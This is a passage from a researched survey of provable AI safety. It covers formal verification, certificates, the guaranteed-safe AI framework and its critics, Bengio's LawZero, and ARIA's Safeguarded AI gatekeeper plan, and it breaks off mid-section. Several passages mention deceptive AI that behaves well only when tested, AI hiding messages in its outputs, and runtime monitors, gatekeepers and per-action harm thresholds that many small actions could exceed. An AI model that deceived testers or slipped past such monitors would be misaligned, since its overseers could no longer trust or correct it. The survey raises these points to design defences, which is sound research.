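# Research programmes and organizations pursuing provable AI safety

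## What is proved, about what, and by whom

Researchers in provable AI safety want claims about the safety of AI systems to rest on mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Most evidence about AI safety today comes from testing. Developers run a system on many inputs, or pay outsiders to attack it, and report what happened. Tests can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. Formal verification, the field's main method, means proving that a system meets a stated requirement in every case covered by a mathematical model of the system.

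Formal verification is older than modern AI, and engineers have long used it on compilers and operating systems. It entered AI safety because some researchers came to doubt that testing could ever justify deploying very powerful systems, and because language models became good enough at writing proofs to reduce the work involved. Those now working on it include a coalition of researchers who proposed "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024, the British government's research agency ARIA, several nonprofits, university groups, the US defence research agency DARPA and a number of companies. Much of what they prove does not concern AI systems, so it is worth checking exactly what any "proof of safety" proves, and about which object.

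### A function that sorts a list

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a tiny program. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations, presents a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. The function inserts one number at a time into its place among those already sorted, as many people do with a hand of cards.

A specification is the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For a sorting function f it has two clauses, which must hold for every list l:

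- f(l) is in order: no number is larger than the one after it.
- f(l) is a permutation of l: it holds the same items, each as many times as before.

If the author forgets the second clause, a function that throws its input away and returns an empty list will pass, and this is easy to prove. The chapter's definition counts the empty list as sorted, since it has no neighbours that could be out of order. Also requiring the output to be as long as the input wouldn't help much, because a function that replaces every number with zero would still pass. In both cases the error is in the requirement, not the proof.

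No proof can repair that kind of fault because, as the textbook points out, a specification starts as an informal requirement in somebody's mind. But one can write the requirement in two ways and prove them equivalent. The chapter does this for "in order", once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing any two positions in the list. The proof of equivalence will then fail if only one version contains a mistake, but not if both contain the same mistake.

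Proofs also concern a model, a mathematical description of the program, and never the running program itself. In the textbook's model, numbers have no upper limit and memory never runs out, but a laptop has limits on both. For a system that acts on the physical world, the description must also include the environment, and researchers then call it a world model.

The proof is by induction. It uses one lemma that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered, and another that insertion neither loses nor duplicates any numbers. Since the function only repeats this insertion, both clauses hold for lists of any length. The textbook's readers write the proof in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, which is software that can check every step of a proof. A small program within it, called the kernel, does the checking.

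Another way to gain confidence in a sorted list is to leave the function unproved and check each answer. The function then returns the ordered list along with a record of each item's original position. A short checking program can go through both once and confirm that neighbours are in order, that the items match the originals and that every original position occurs exactly once. Such a record is a certificate, meaning evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check, and whose validity implies the property claimed. Unlike a proof about the function, which covers all future runs, a certificate covers only one answer.

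Either way, the guarantee depends on components that nobody has proved correct, which are together called the trusted computing base. For the sorting function, it includes the proof assistant's kernel, the compiler that turns the function into machine code, and the processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) gives three reasons why security proofs have failed: the logic was wrong, the assumptions were unrealistic, or the property did not mean what people thought it meant. A proof assistant checks the logic, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions are realistic and whether the property means what they intend.

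### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

Finding a proof can take years of skilled work, but checking one is mechanical. The kernel compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and accepts or rejects it. The result doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so even an unreliable or hostile AI model can supply a useful one. If the proof is wrong, the kernel rejects it and only some computing time is lost. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, describes this asymmetry between finding and checking proofs as the foundation of the entire field.

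Language models have become fairly good at finding proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for "vericoding", a task in which an AI model receives a specification and must write code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which works on Rust code) and 27% in Lean. These results predate the current generation of models.

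All this assumes that somebody other than the AI has chosen the statement to prove. An AI that chose its own specification could submit the empty-list function with a valid proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme of that name, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proving scales up, and wants humans to focus their auditing there. The official guidance for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, divides the work in the same way. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, then gives it and the supposed proof to separate checking tools. The guidance reserves this procedure for high-risk situations, such as "unaligned AI".

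The checking software can be wrong too. On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a fault outside the kernel. So the trusted computing base is somewhat larger than the kernel.

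### Three things that "provable AI safety" can mean

"Provable AI safety" covers proofs about a trained network, about a larger system that contains one, and about software or answers that an AI produces. People who use the phrase don't always say which they mean, and the guarantees differ a great deal.

**Proofs about a trained network** treat the network as a fixed mathematical function and establish limits on its outputs for every input in a stated set. A typical proof for an image classifier shows that the label stays the same for every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel. This covers far more images than anyone could test, but it does not show that the original label was right, and it does not extend to a different photograph. University groups do most of this work and hold an annual competition for their tools. The requirement must be written as a formula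 over inputs and outputs, and nobody has such a formula for "the chatbot does not mislead its user".

**Proofs about a larger system** cover, for example, a power grid together with the neural network that controls it. The guaranteed-safe AI proposal, which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, seeks proofs of this kind, as did ARIA's original plan. Ammann concedes that directly proving that such a network keeps a grid stable may not be feasible, and hopes certificates will work instead.

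The classic certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function. It assigns each state x of the system a number V(x), which is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls with every move the system can make. For example, V could be the energy of a ball rolling to rest at the bottom of a bowl. If such a V exists then, under mild assumptions, the system settles at the desired state. To prove this, a checker only has to confirm the three conditions on V across the states in question, without tracing the system's possible future paths. When a system is too complicated for anyone to write V down by hand, researchers train a second neural network to serve as V and then verify the conditions for that network.

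Ammann also describes a design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The main controller can be an unverified neural network, provided that the monitor hands control to the backup in time and the backup can recover from every state in which it might have to take over. The proof then depends on the monitor, the backup and the world model. If the real grid behaves in a way that the world model excludes, the guarantee no longer holds.

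**Proofs about what an AI produces** do not cover the AI itself. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI model with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean. The translation passed the library's test suite, and the model then proved it correct for every possible input. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the proof assistant's chief architect, says nobody had expected this to be possible yet. *who watches the watchers* (2026) reports that automated testing with malformed files later found a missing size check in the library's archive-reading code and a memory overflow in the runtime on which Lean programs depend. Neither bug contradicted a theorem, because the missing check fell outside the specification and the runtime was part of the trusted computing base.

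Evidence can accompany answers as well as code. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) uses the term "certifiable machine learning" for systems that deliver a checkable certificate with each result.

Most of the money and staff now go to proofs about software, or to the tools for them. The Lean organization and other nonprofits build the tools, companies sell verified code, and ARIA is focusing its applications work on cybersecurity first. DARPA's best-known programme in the area, HACMS, verified vehicle software, including that of a manned helicopter, but did not involve AI. The work has shifted toward software because software has far clearer specifications than the physical world or human wishes. But a proof that code written by an AI is correct gives no assurance about what the same AI will do when asked for something else.

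### What proof has cost

Formal verification stayed rare for decades because it took so much work. According to ARIA, verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. (A microkernel is the minimal core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) ARIA also reports that CompCert, a C compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of Coq proof.

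Klein and colleagues, who did the seL4 work, count 2.2 person-years for designing and writing the microkernel, 20.5 for proving that the code meets its specification and 4.1 for proving security properties such as confidentiality. The total of 26.8 is probably the source of ARIA's figure. But nine of the 20.5 went into general tools and libraries, and the team estimated that building and proving a new microkernel by the same methods would take 8 person-years without the security proofs, or nearly 1,200 lines per person-year. They also put their cost at $362 per line, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at a lower level of assurance.

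In another respect, the figure of 9,300 lines overstates how much was verified. *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the first complete proof in 2009 covered 7,500 lines of C and omitted the boot code and 600 lines of assembly. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code it covered. Verification exposed 144 bugs in the C code, where earlier testing and student projects had found 16.

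Even a finished proof of this size has limits. The models behind the seL4 proofs do not include time, so the confidentiality theorem does not rule out one program learning another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* explains that CompCert's theorem guarantees that the compiled program behaves only in ways the source program allows. The theorem does not cover programs whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, such as one that writes past the end of an array, or the final assembling and linking. Aviation engineers still value the guarantee. In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced that the compiler had qualified for use on a flight computer of the ATR 42/72 aircraft.

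### The main bodies

ARIA's programme is a bet that AI can reduce these costs, and its 2026 funding call offers £20m to test this on security-critical software. The Lean FRO maintains Lean. It is a focused research organization, meaning a nonprofit that exists for a limited time to build a public scientific tool. It has 20 engineers, according to de Moura in *Lean*.

| Body | Type | Funder and budget | Dates | What is proved |
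|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI coalition | Group of researchers | No joint budget published | Proposal of May 2024 | A framework for proofs about systems that contain AI |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | UK government agency | UK government; £20m for the 2026 cybersecurity call alone | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Security-critical software first, control systems later |
| Lean FRO | Nonprofit | Philanthropic donations | Since August 2023 | Any theorem that users state in Lean |
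| Atlas Computing and similar groups | Nonprofits | Differs by group | Differs by group | Code, by way of tools for specification and proof |
| University groups | Academic | Research grants, the US National Science Foundation and European Research Council among the sources | Continuing | Trained networks and systems that contain them |
| Trustworthy Systems | Research group | National ICT Australia, during the original seL4 work | First seL4 proof 2005 to 2009 | An operating-system microkernel |
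| DARPA, HACMS | US defence agency | US government | Results published in 2017 | Vehicle control software |
| AbsInt and other companies | Commercial | Customers and investors | Continuing | Compilers, other software and AI outputs |

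## The guaranteed-safe AI proposal, its authors and its critics

Several researchers had separately drawn up plans of this kind before they worked together. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. He built on an idea from Eric Drexler, who published his own account, *The Open Agency Model*, in 2023. Drexler wanted to divide the work of a powerful AI among separate parts that state a problem, solve it and check the solution, instead of trusting it all to one opaque system. Dalrymple's version was so complex that other researchers wrote *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* in April 2023 to explain it. He has since marked his post as largely outdated because his thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme replaced it.

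Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that only mathematical proof can guarantee control over an AI with general, human-level abilities. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do the impossible. Their plan is built on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will meet a stated specification. Computer chips would run only such code, and drones, factories and DNA synthesizers would also check a proof before acting. Neural networks would help to discover algorithms and write proofs, but the pair expected that most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, whose inner workings seemed too messy to verify.

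Dalrymple recalled in the discussion under *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* that he and Tegmark had met and talked about how similar their plans were. At the Bletchley Summit on AI safety in November 2023, he, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell realized that all four were working along similar lines. They call this a key cause of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which gave the coalition its name. The paper has 17 authors from 13 institutions, listed here with their affiliations at the time.

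| Institution | Authors | What they brought |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA | David Dalrymple | The overall architecture; lead author |
| Oxford | Joar Skalse, Alessandro Abate | Theory of how learned goals go wrong (Skalse, also lead author); automatic design of verified controllers (Abate) |
| Mila and University of Montreal | Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks that estimate how probable different theories are |
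| UC Berkeley | Stuart Russell, Sanjit Seshia | "Provably beneficial" AI (Russell); formal methods for systems containing AI (Seshia) |
| MIT | Max Tegmark, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Joshua Tenenbaum | Provably compliant hardware and software (Tegmark); world models written as probabilistic programs (Tan, Tenenbaum) |
| Beneficial AI Research | Steve Omohundro | Provably compliant systems, with Tegmark |
| xAI | Christian Szegedy | Automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal proofs |
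| Cornell | Joseph Halpern | Formal definitions of causation and harm |
| Stanford | Clark Barrett | Automated reasoning |
| Carnegie Mellon | Ding Zhao | Safety of robots and vehicles |
| Columbia | Jeannette Wing | A research agenda for trustworthy AI |
| FAR AI | Ben Goldhaber | Coordination of the project |
| Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems | Nora Ammann | Coordination of the project |

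Tegmark (2023), in the December talk *Provably Safe AI*, wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics. The larger group's 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI also accepts weaker guarantees, namely an upper limit on the probability of harm and, in some cases, an estimate that becomes reliable only as computing time grows. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, therefore treat "provably safe" AI as one strategy within the broader "guaranteed safe" family.

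### World model, specification and verifier

The framework combines an AI with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier shows how far the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification if the world model is right. In the formal version, π is the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from its observations, and m is the world model. The specification assigns the pair a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set this range by collective deliberation.

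For each state and action, the model m can return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A model of a pedestrian could allow any chance between 0 and 10% that she steps into the road, and the guarantee would have to hold across that entire range. The proposal includes this option to account for uncertainty about the odds themselves, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

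They argue against relying on tests alone because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a deceptive AI might recognize a test and behave well only there. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They concede that a million miles without a driver's intervention suggests a self-driving car fails less than once per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. Even this inference is too strong, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure.

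Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Component | Scale | A low level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | Level 4: a model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics |
| Specification | 0 to 7 | Level 1: human judges go by intuition | Level 6: people write out comprehensive safety properties in a formal language |
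| Verifier | 0 to 10 | Level 1: improvised tests | Level 9: a bound that the true probability of failure can't exceed |

The highest level of each scale is extreme. Level 5 for the world model means using no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A Level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context. At Level 10, the verifier's proof is short enough for people to read and check. The proposal treats this as unnecessary if a small trusted program can check the proof.

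"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says a strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. Level 6 testing would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for what share of possible inputs the verifier has covered when it stops, and without that a developer has no number to act on. The Level 8 requirement is in tension with the paper's definition, which also accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit.

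One system can mix levels. In the paper's self-driving example, the specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, and the world model is a set of traffic scenarios with probabilistic models of roads, weather and other drivers. Monitors check during the drive whether the scenarios' assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with fewer rules to satisfy and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The paper gives eight examples, ranging from a tool that translates C programs into Rust to an AI that designs ways to stabilize the climate. The code translator needs little more than a model of program inputs and attackers, while the climate agent needs a model of the Earth.

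### What a wrong model costs

Suppose a verifier has proved that the probability of harm is at most 0.0001 if the world model is right, and that the model is wrong with probability 0.01. If nobody knows what the system will do when the model is wrong, the only safe assumption is that it will cause harm. Then:

P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010099, or about 0.0101.

About 99% of this bound comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Proving that there is no risk at all under the model would lower the bound only to 0.0100, while halving the chance of model error would lower it to about 0.0051. Additional effort is therefore rarely best spent on the proof. No theorem supplies the 0.01 chance of model error, so somebody has to estimate it from experience with the model, which is the kind of evidence that proof was supposed to improve on.

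Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001, this lower bound is 99% over 100 steps, about 90% over 1,000 and 37% over 10,000.

The guaranteed-safe AI proposal suggests deploying a system for a short period and verifying it again before renewal, which makes each proof easier. Renewal alone does not reduce the total risk. If each step has an independent 0.01% chance of failure, a hundred periods of 100 steps still have only a 37% chance of passing without one. Renewal helps if someone checks during each period whether the model has begun to fail, and corrects it.

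### Modelling the physical world

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) singles out two critiques as the most substantive. They are Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal methods. He attended the workshop where the 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI paper took shape and was offered co-authorship, but didn't believe the paper's core claims.

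Dickson's main point is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. His example is the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used a formal tool to rule out flaws in the lander's computer design. That proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had earlier quoted a similar worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Some of the people most alarmed about AI agree. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book warning against superintelligence, calls a literal proof that such a system will be good probably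 impossible even in principle.

Ammann replies that a world model only has to be sound, not exact, meaning that every statement in it must be true. For example, a model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value, which is enough if 50 degrees is safe. Similarly, a model can include everything a driver might do, without predicting what she will do, and the verifier checks every possibility. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions well enough. Ammann's reply is persuasive here too, because a model that only sets limits needs less detailed measurements.

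But soundness is a claim about the world, and only evidence can support it. An overly cautious model can also rule out useful action. If a model allows every car on the motorway to swerve at any moment, no plan that involves driving can be proved safe. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's reply, calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are sound and still permit useful action. That seems too sweeping for railways or power grids, where engineers already work with safety margins, but advocates have to show case by case that such models can be built. One of Ammann's examples, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, doesn't show this. Its makers approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs, well enough for the robot to beat most human players, but, as she notes, the approximation has no certified limit on its error.

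The coalition has two further answers. One is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, though it doesn't show that a proof based on those assumptions is worth the effort. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only moves the problem elsewhere, and he would rather people analyse the threats directly. The other answer is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. It might, but those models could be inside a network that nobody can interpret, while the framework requires models that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.

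Run-time monitoring is the more practical safeguard. It also makes proofs easier, because in Ammann's design with a monitor and a backup controller, the verifier only has to check two steps ahead. Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but the guarantee holds only while the model is right, which is what the monitor checks. Speed is a more serious limitation. A monitor can switch a power station to the backup controller in time if trouble builds up over minutes, but it can't undo the release of a virus or the theft of a password.

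### The DNA synthesizer

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both criticize the proposal's most ambitious application, which is to stop people from making dangerous DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their plan with an example in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and pay a laboratory to make it. Under their scheme, the design program, the chips it runs on and the DNA synthesizer would each work only with a proof of safety. In the 2024 paper, an AI agent would check that the risk from any given sequence stays below a conservative limit.

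Dickson answers that nobody can predict the effect of a new virus without simulating a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds puts the gap at a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

In reply, Ammann proposes testing only whether a virus can enter a human cell, without predicting the illness it would cause. Researchers would model each protein of the virus against each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. The test trades precision for soundness, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current abilities. The test also doesn't cover DNA inserted directly into a cell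 with gene-editing tools, which Dickson mentions too.

Omohundro gives a different answer in a comment on the same post. He says he and Tegmark never proposed that a machine should work out which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the synthesizer would reject anything not on it. Software engineers could specify such a check and prove it correct today, without having to model the biology. But this is a much weaker guarantee than the one in the 2023 paper, in which an AI would only produce biochemical designs "provably safe for humans". The list would be only as good as the board's knowledge, and each new medicine would have to wait for the board's approval.

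### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, someone would have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, asking how one would formalize the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation. Forbidding advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful requires a way to read beliefs out of a network. A simpler stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimizes for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

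An appendix to the paper defines an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that leaves a patient at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, when another drug would have left her at 0.8. The prescription harmed her if the default is 0.6 but not if it is 0.3, even though her condition and the alternative are the same in both cases. The definition is precise, but applying it requires somebody to choose these numbers for every outcome that might matter. The authors call it only a starting point.

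Dickson raises the same question about misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where its answers will end up. The problem also arises in pure software. An engineer needs a description of a program and its attackers to prove that the program resists attack. Proving that it will never damage any other system on the internet would also require a description of all those systems.

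The coalition's main answer is to avoid defining harm in general. Ammann would specify which states a particular system may enter, such as a range of voltages for a power grid. Seshia's work offers another approach, which is to specify the whole system rather than its parts. Nobody can write a formula for correctly recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalize. The authors also expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

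This works for machines with a defined job but doesn't answer the objection for general assistants. Ammann says she doesn't consider the approach promising for building safe chatbots, since natural language is too open a domain. Yet she also wants it to cover systems so capable that talking to them directly may be unsafe, because they could manipulate people. One commenter asked her how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology.

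In her post, Ammann answers this partly by restricting what such a system can output. If the AI must prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists, it can only hand over that solution or decline. That choice carries at most one bit of information, so the AI can't hide a message in its wording or design. Few engineering problems have exactly one acceptable solution, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice can contain, at some loss of rigour. Such an AI might well be safer to use, but people could ask it far fewer things.

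### Hardware, people and scale

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that her synthesizer matches the one described in the proof, since it could contain a manufacturing fault or a hidden circuit. A user of an online chatbot can't even inspect the machine. He concludes that such guarantees would require intensive, continuous physical inspections, and that AI companies probably wouldn't agree to them. This objection bears on the coalition's hope that, under treaties, rivals could check each other's proofs with minimal trust.

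Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. Drawing on the 2023 paper, they propose verifying the hardware as well, from sensors and memory up to processors, and having devices erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. This would leave fewer things to trust, but one would still have to trust the factory and the people who hold the keys. Omohundro concedes in his comment that proofs against physical attackers go beyond today's common practice, so the coalition's hardware proposal is still a research programme rather than a working solution.

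The proposal holds up better against the objection that networks are too big to verify. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than any formal tool can usefully handle. Omohundro agrees that verifying such networks directly is unlikely to be practical. The gatekeeper design doesn't require it, because the AI must supply a proof with each answer and the gatekeeper checks only that proof. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the approach is uncompetitive, because ordinary software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Anyone can also turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent, he notes, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the replies, so a gatekeeper helps only where everyone has to go through it.

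Critics and supporters also disagree about timing. Dickson accepts that AI is getting better at proofs but sees little sign that it will soon build adequate models of physics or biology, which he considers harder. Ammann cites a rise in AI scores from 26% to 63% within a year on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems. Machine-written proofs have advanced much further since then, as the verified translation of zlib shows. This progress supports her case on proofs, which Dickson had already accepted, but not on models of physics or biology. Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects that would serve as tests.

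### What the authors did next

The coalition has never become an organization. Its members keep in touch through seminars, newsletters and workshops, and argue with their critics in public. FAR AI, where Goldhaber worked when the paper appeared, published Tegmark's and Hatfield-Dodds's talks. Goldhaber and Ammann explained the framework to a wider audience in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The coalition has no official position. In her reply to the critics, Ammann speaks only for herself and does not present the approach as a cure for all AI risk. Omohundro holds that any approach effective against powerful AI must use formal methods.

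Several authors have since pursued their own parts of the plan. Dalrymple took his to ARIA, and Ammann wrote the 2026 thesis for the programme there. Barrett and Seshia now write about certificates that accompany an AI's answers. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is the largest new organization to come out of the group.

*New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. The Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences are among its donors, as is Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reports that Bengio chose a nonprofit to protect the research from commercial and government pressure. He expected the money to last about 18 months, until the end of 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). LawZero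 says a later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to more than $35 million. At the original rate of spending, the additional $5 million would pay for about three more months.

LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It is meant to speed up research and supervise other AI systems. As a supervisor, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

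This follows from Bengio's proposal in the 2024 paper to train a network to estimate the probability of each possible theory of the world, given the data, and to keep improving the estimate as it gets more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues place a world model of this kind at Level 2, or Level 4 if it passes further checks. This method does not prove that a particular action is safe. The threshold also applies to each action separately. If it were 0.001, an agent could take 10,000 actions, each with an estimated probability of harm just below that, and cause about ten harms even if every estimate were correct.

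LawZero's main theoretical result so far is a safety argument for the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions. An abstract on Yoshua Bengio's website describes a predictor that learns from statements in ordinary language, each with context such as whether it is an established fact or somebody's claim. Bengio and his co-authors argue that the predictor could honestly predict what agents will do without becoming an agent that chooses its outputs to achieve goals. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his recent research had raised his optimism "by a big margin". The predictor is trained to approximate the ideal probabilities, so the argument's practical value depends on how closely a real network matches them. LawZero would also need a proven limit on the remaining error to turn the argument into a guarantee in the 2024 paper's strong sense.

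## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: its plan, its money and its changes of course

Dalrymple took his version of guaranteed safe AI to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The agency backed it with £59m, which is more than LawZero has raised. Parliament created ARIA, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. ARIA pays outside teams of scientists and engineers, which it calls Creators, to do research that probably wouldn't happen otherwise.

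Each programme depends heavily on its director, who writes a thesis about what to attempt and then directs the review, selection and funding of projects. Experts inside and outside the agency assess the proposals, but they only advise. The director has to justify the choices internally, and ARIA judges the portfolio as a whole rather than each project. A director can also abandon part of a plan at short notice, as Dalrymple eventually did.

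### The gatekeeper plan of 2024

Dalrymple shared the coalition's doubts about relying on tests. Suppose testers try 1,000 situations picked at random and the system never fails. They can then be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of situations of that kind. To get the figure below 1 in 10,000 they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and they would still know little about other kinds of situation. In ARIA's original thesis of February 2024, he asked for a guarantee of this form instead:

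for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

Here C is a set of conditions in which the system might start work, I is the possibly infinite family of all conditions that the modellers consider plausible, and p is the highest acceptable risk.

A "gatekeeper" would enforce the rule by letting an AI system into use only with a valid proof. The workflow had four steps:

1. Experts and other affected people, with help from AI models of roughly human ability, write a world model and a safety specification. People review every change, as programmers review code.
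2. A more powerful AI, possibly far beyond human ability, produces a controller for one particular task, along with a proof that the controller meets the specification.
3. A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the proof.
4. If the proof passes, the operator deploys the controller and monitors whether the real world still fits the model.

The thesis includes a sample specification. In words, it requires that

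P(someone suffers harm with the AI in control who would have escaped it if the AI had done nothing) < 0.0001.

This formula counts only harm that the AI adds, so the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the AI's inaction would leave a power grid without the constant control it needs, the comparison case is a blackout, and the formula ignores any harm the AI does to people whom the blackout would have harmed anyway. The modellers would need a more sensible comparison, such as the grid under its present operator.

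Ordinary users would never deal with the powerful AI directly. ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), a later call for proposals, described a secure production facility that would contain frontier AI and use it to make narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this by the programme's end in at least one domain worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials more efficiently.

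He divided the work into three Technical Areas, each meant to refute a particular doubt:

- **Scaffolding (TA1)** addressed the doubt that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world. Teams would develop languages and software with which people who aren't mathematicians could model a power grid or an epidemic, and then combine the models, since a lockdown changes the demand for electricity.
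- **Machine learning (TA2)** addressed the doubt that provably safe systems could compete with ordinary AI. ARIA wanted a controller that had proven limits on its risk and also outperformed uncertified ones, at least in simulation.
- **Applications (TA3)** addressed the doubt that anyone would adopt such systems. The goal was an organization that kept one running in its actual operations.

Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile. His larger, political hope was that scientists around the world would agree that gatekeepers are feasible and that systems built with them could protect humanity from rogue AIs in less than 15 years. He also wanted them to agree that these systems would meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

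On those terms, his simplified game-theoretic model had a cooperative Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. The leading players could then agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers, and each would have reason to keep the agreement. A longer wait or a smaller payoff would make breaking it more tempting, so the argument depended on profitable demonstrations as well as correct theorems.

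The plan also set different levels of secrecy for the three areas. Scaffolding would be open to everyone, so that rivals could check each other's proofs with the same tools. Application teams could keep their products proprietary. The machine-learning work would be done under strict security, because a method for making an AI reliably meet any specification would also make it meet a harmful one.

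### Budgets and awards

ARIA issued a separate call for each part of the programme. It began with theory because, as it explained in April 2024, most of the thesis depended on whether that work made progress. The sociotechnical teams study how the public should help decide which risks are acceptable. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice from the government's innovation network, gives their budget.

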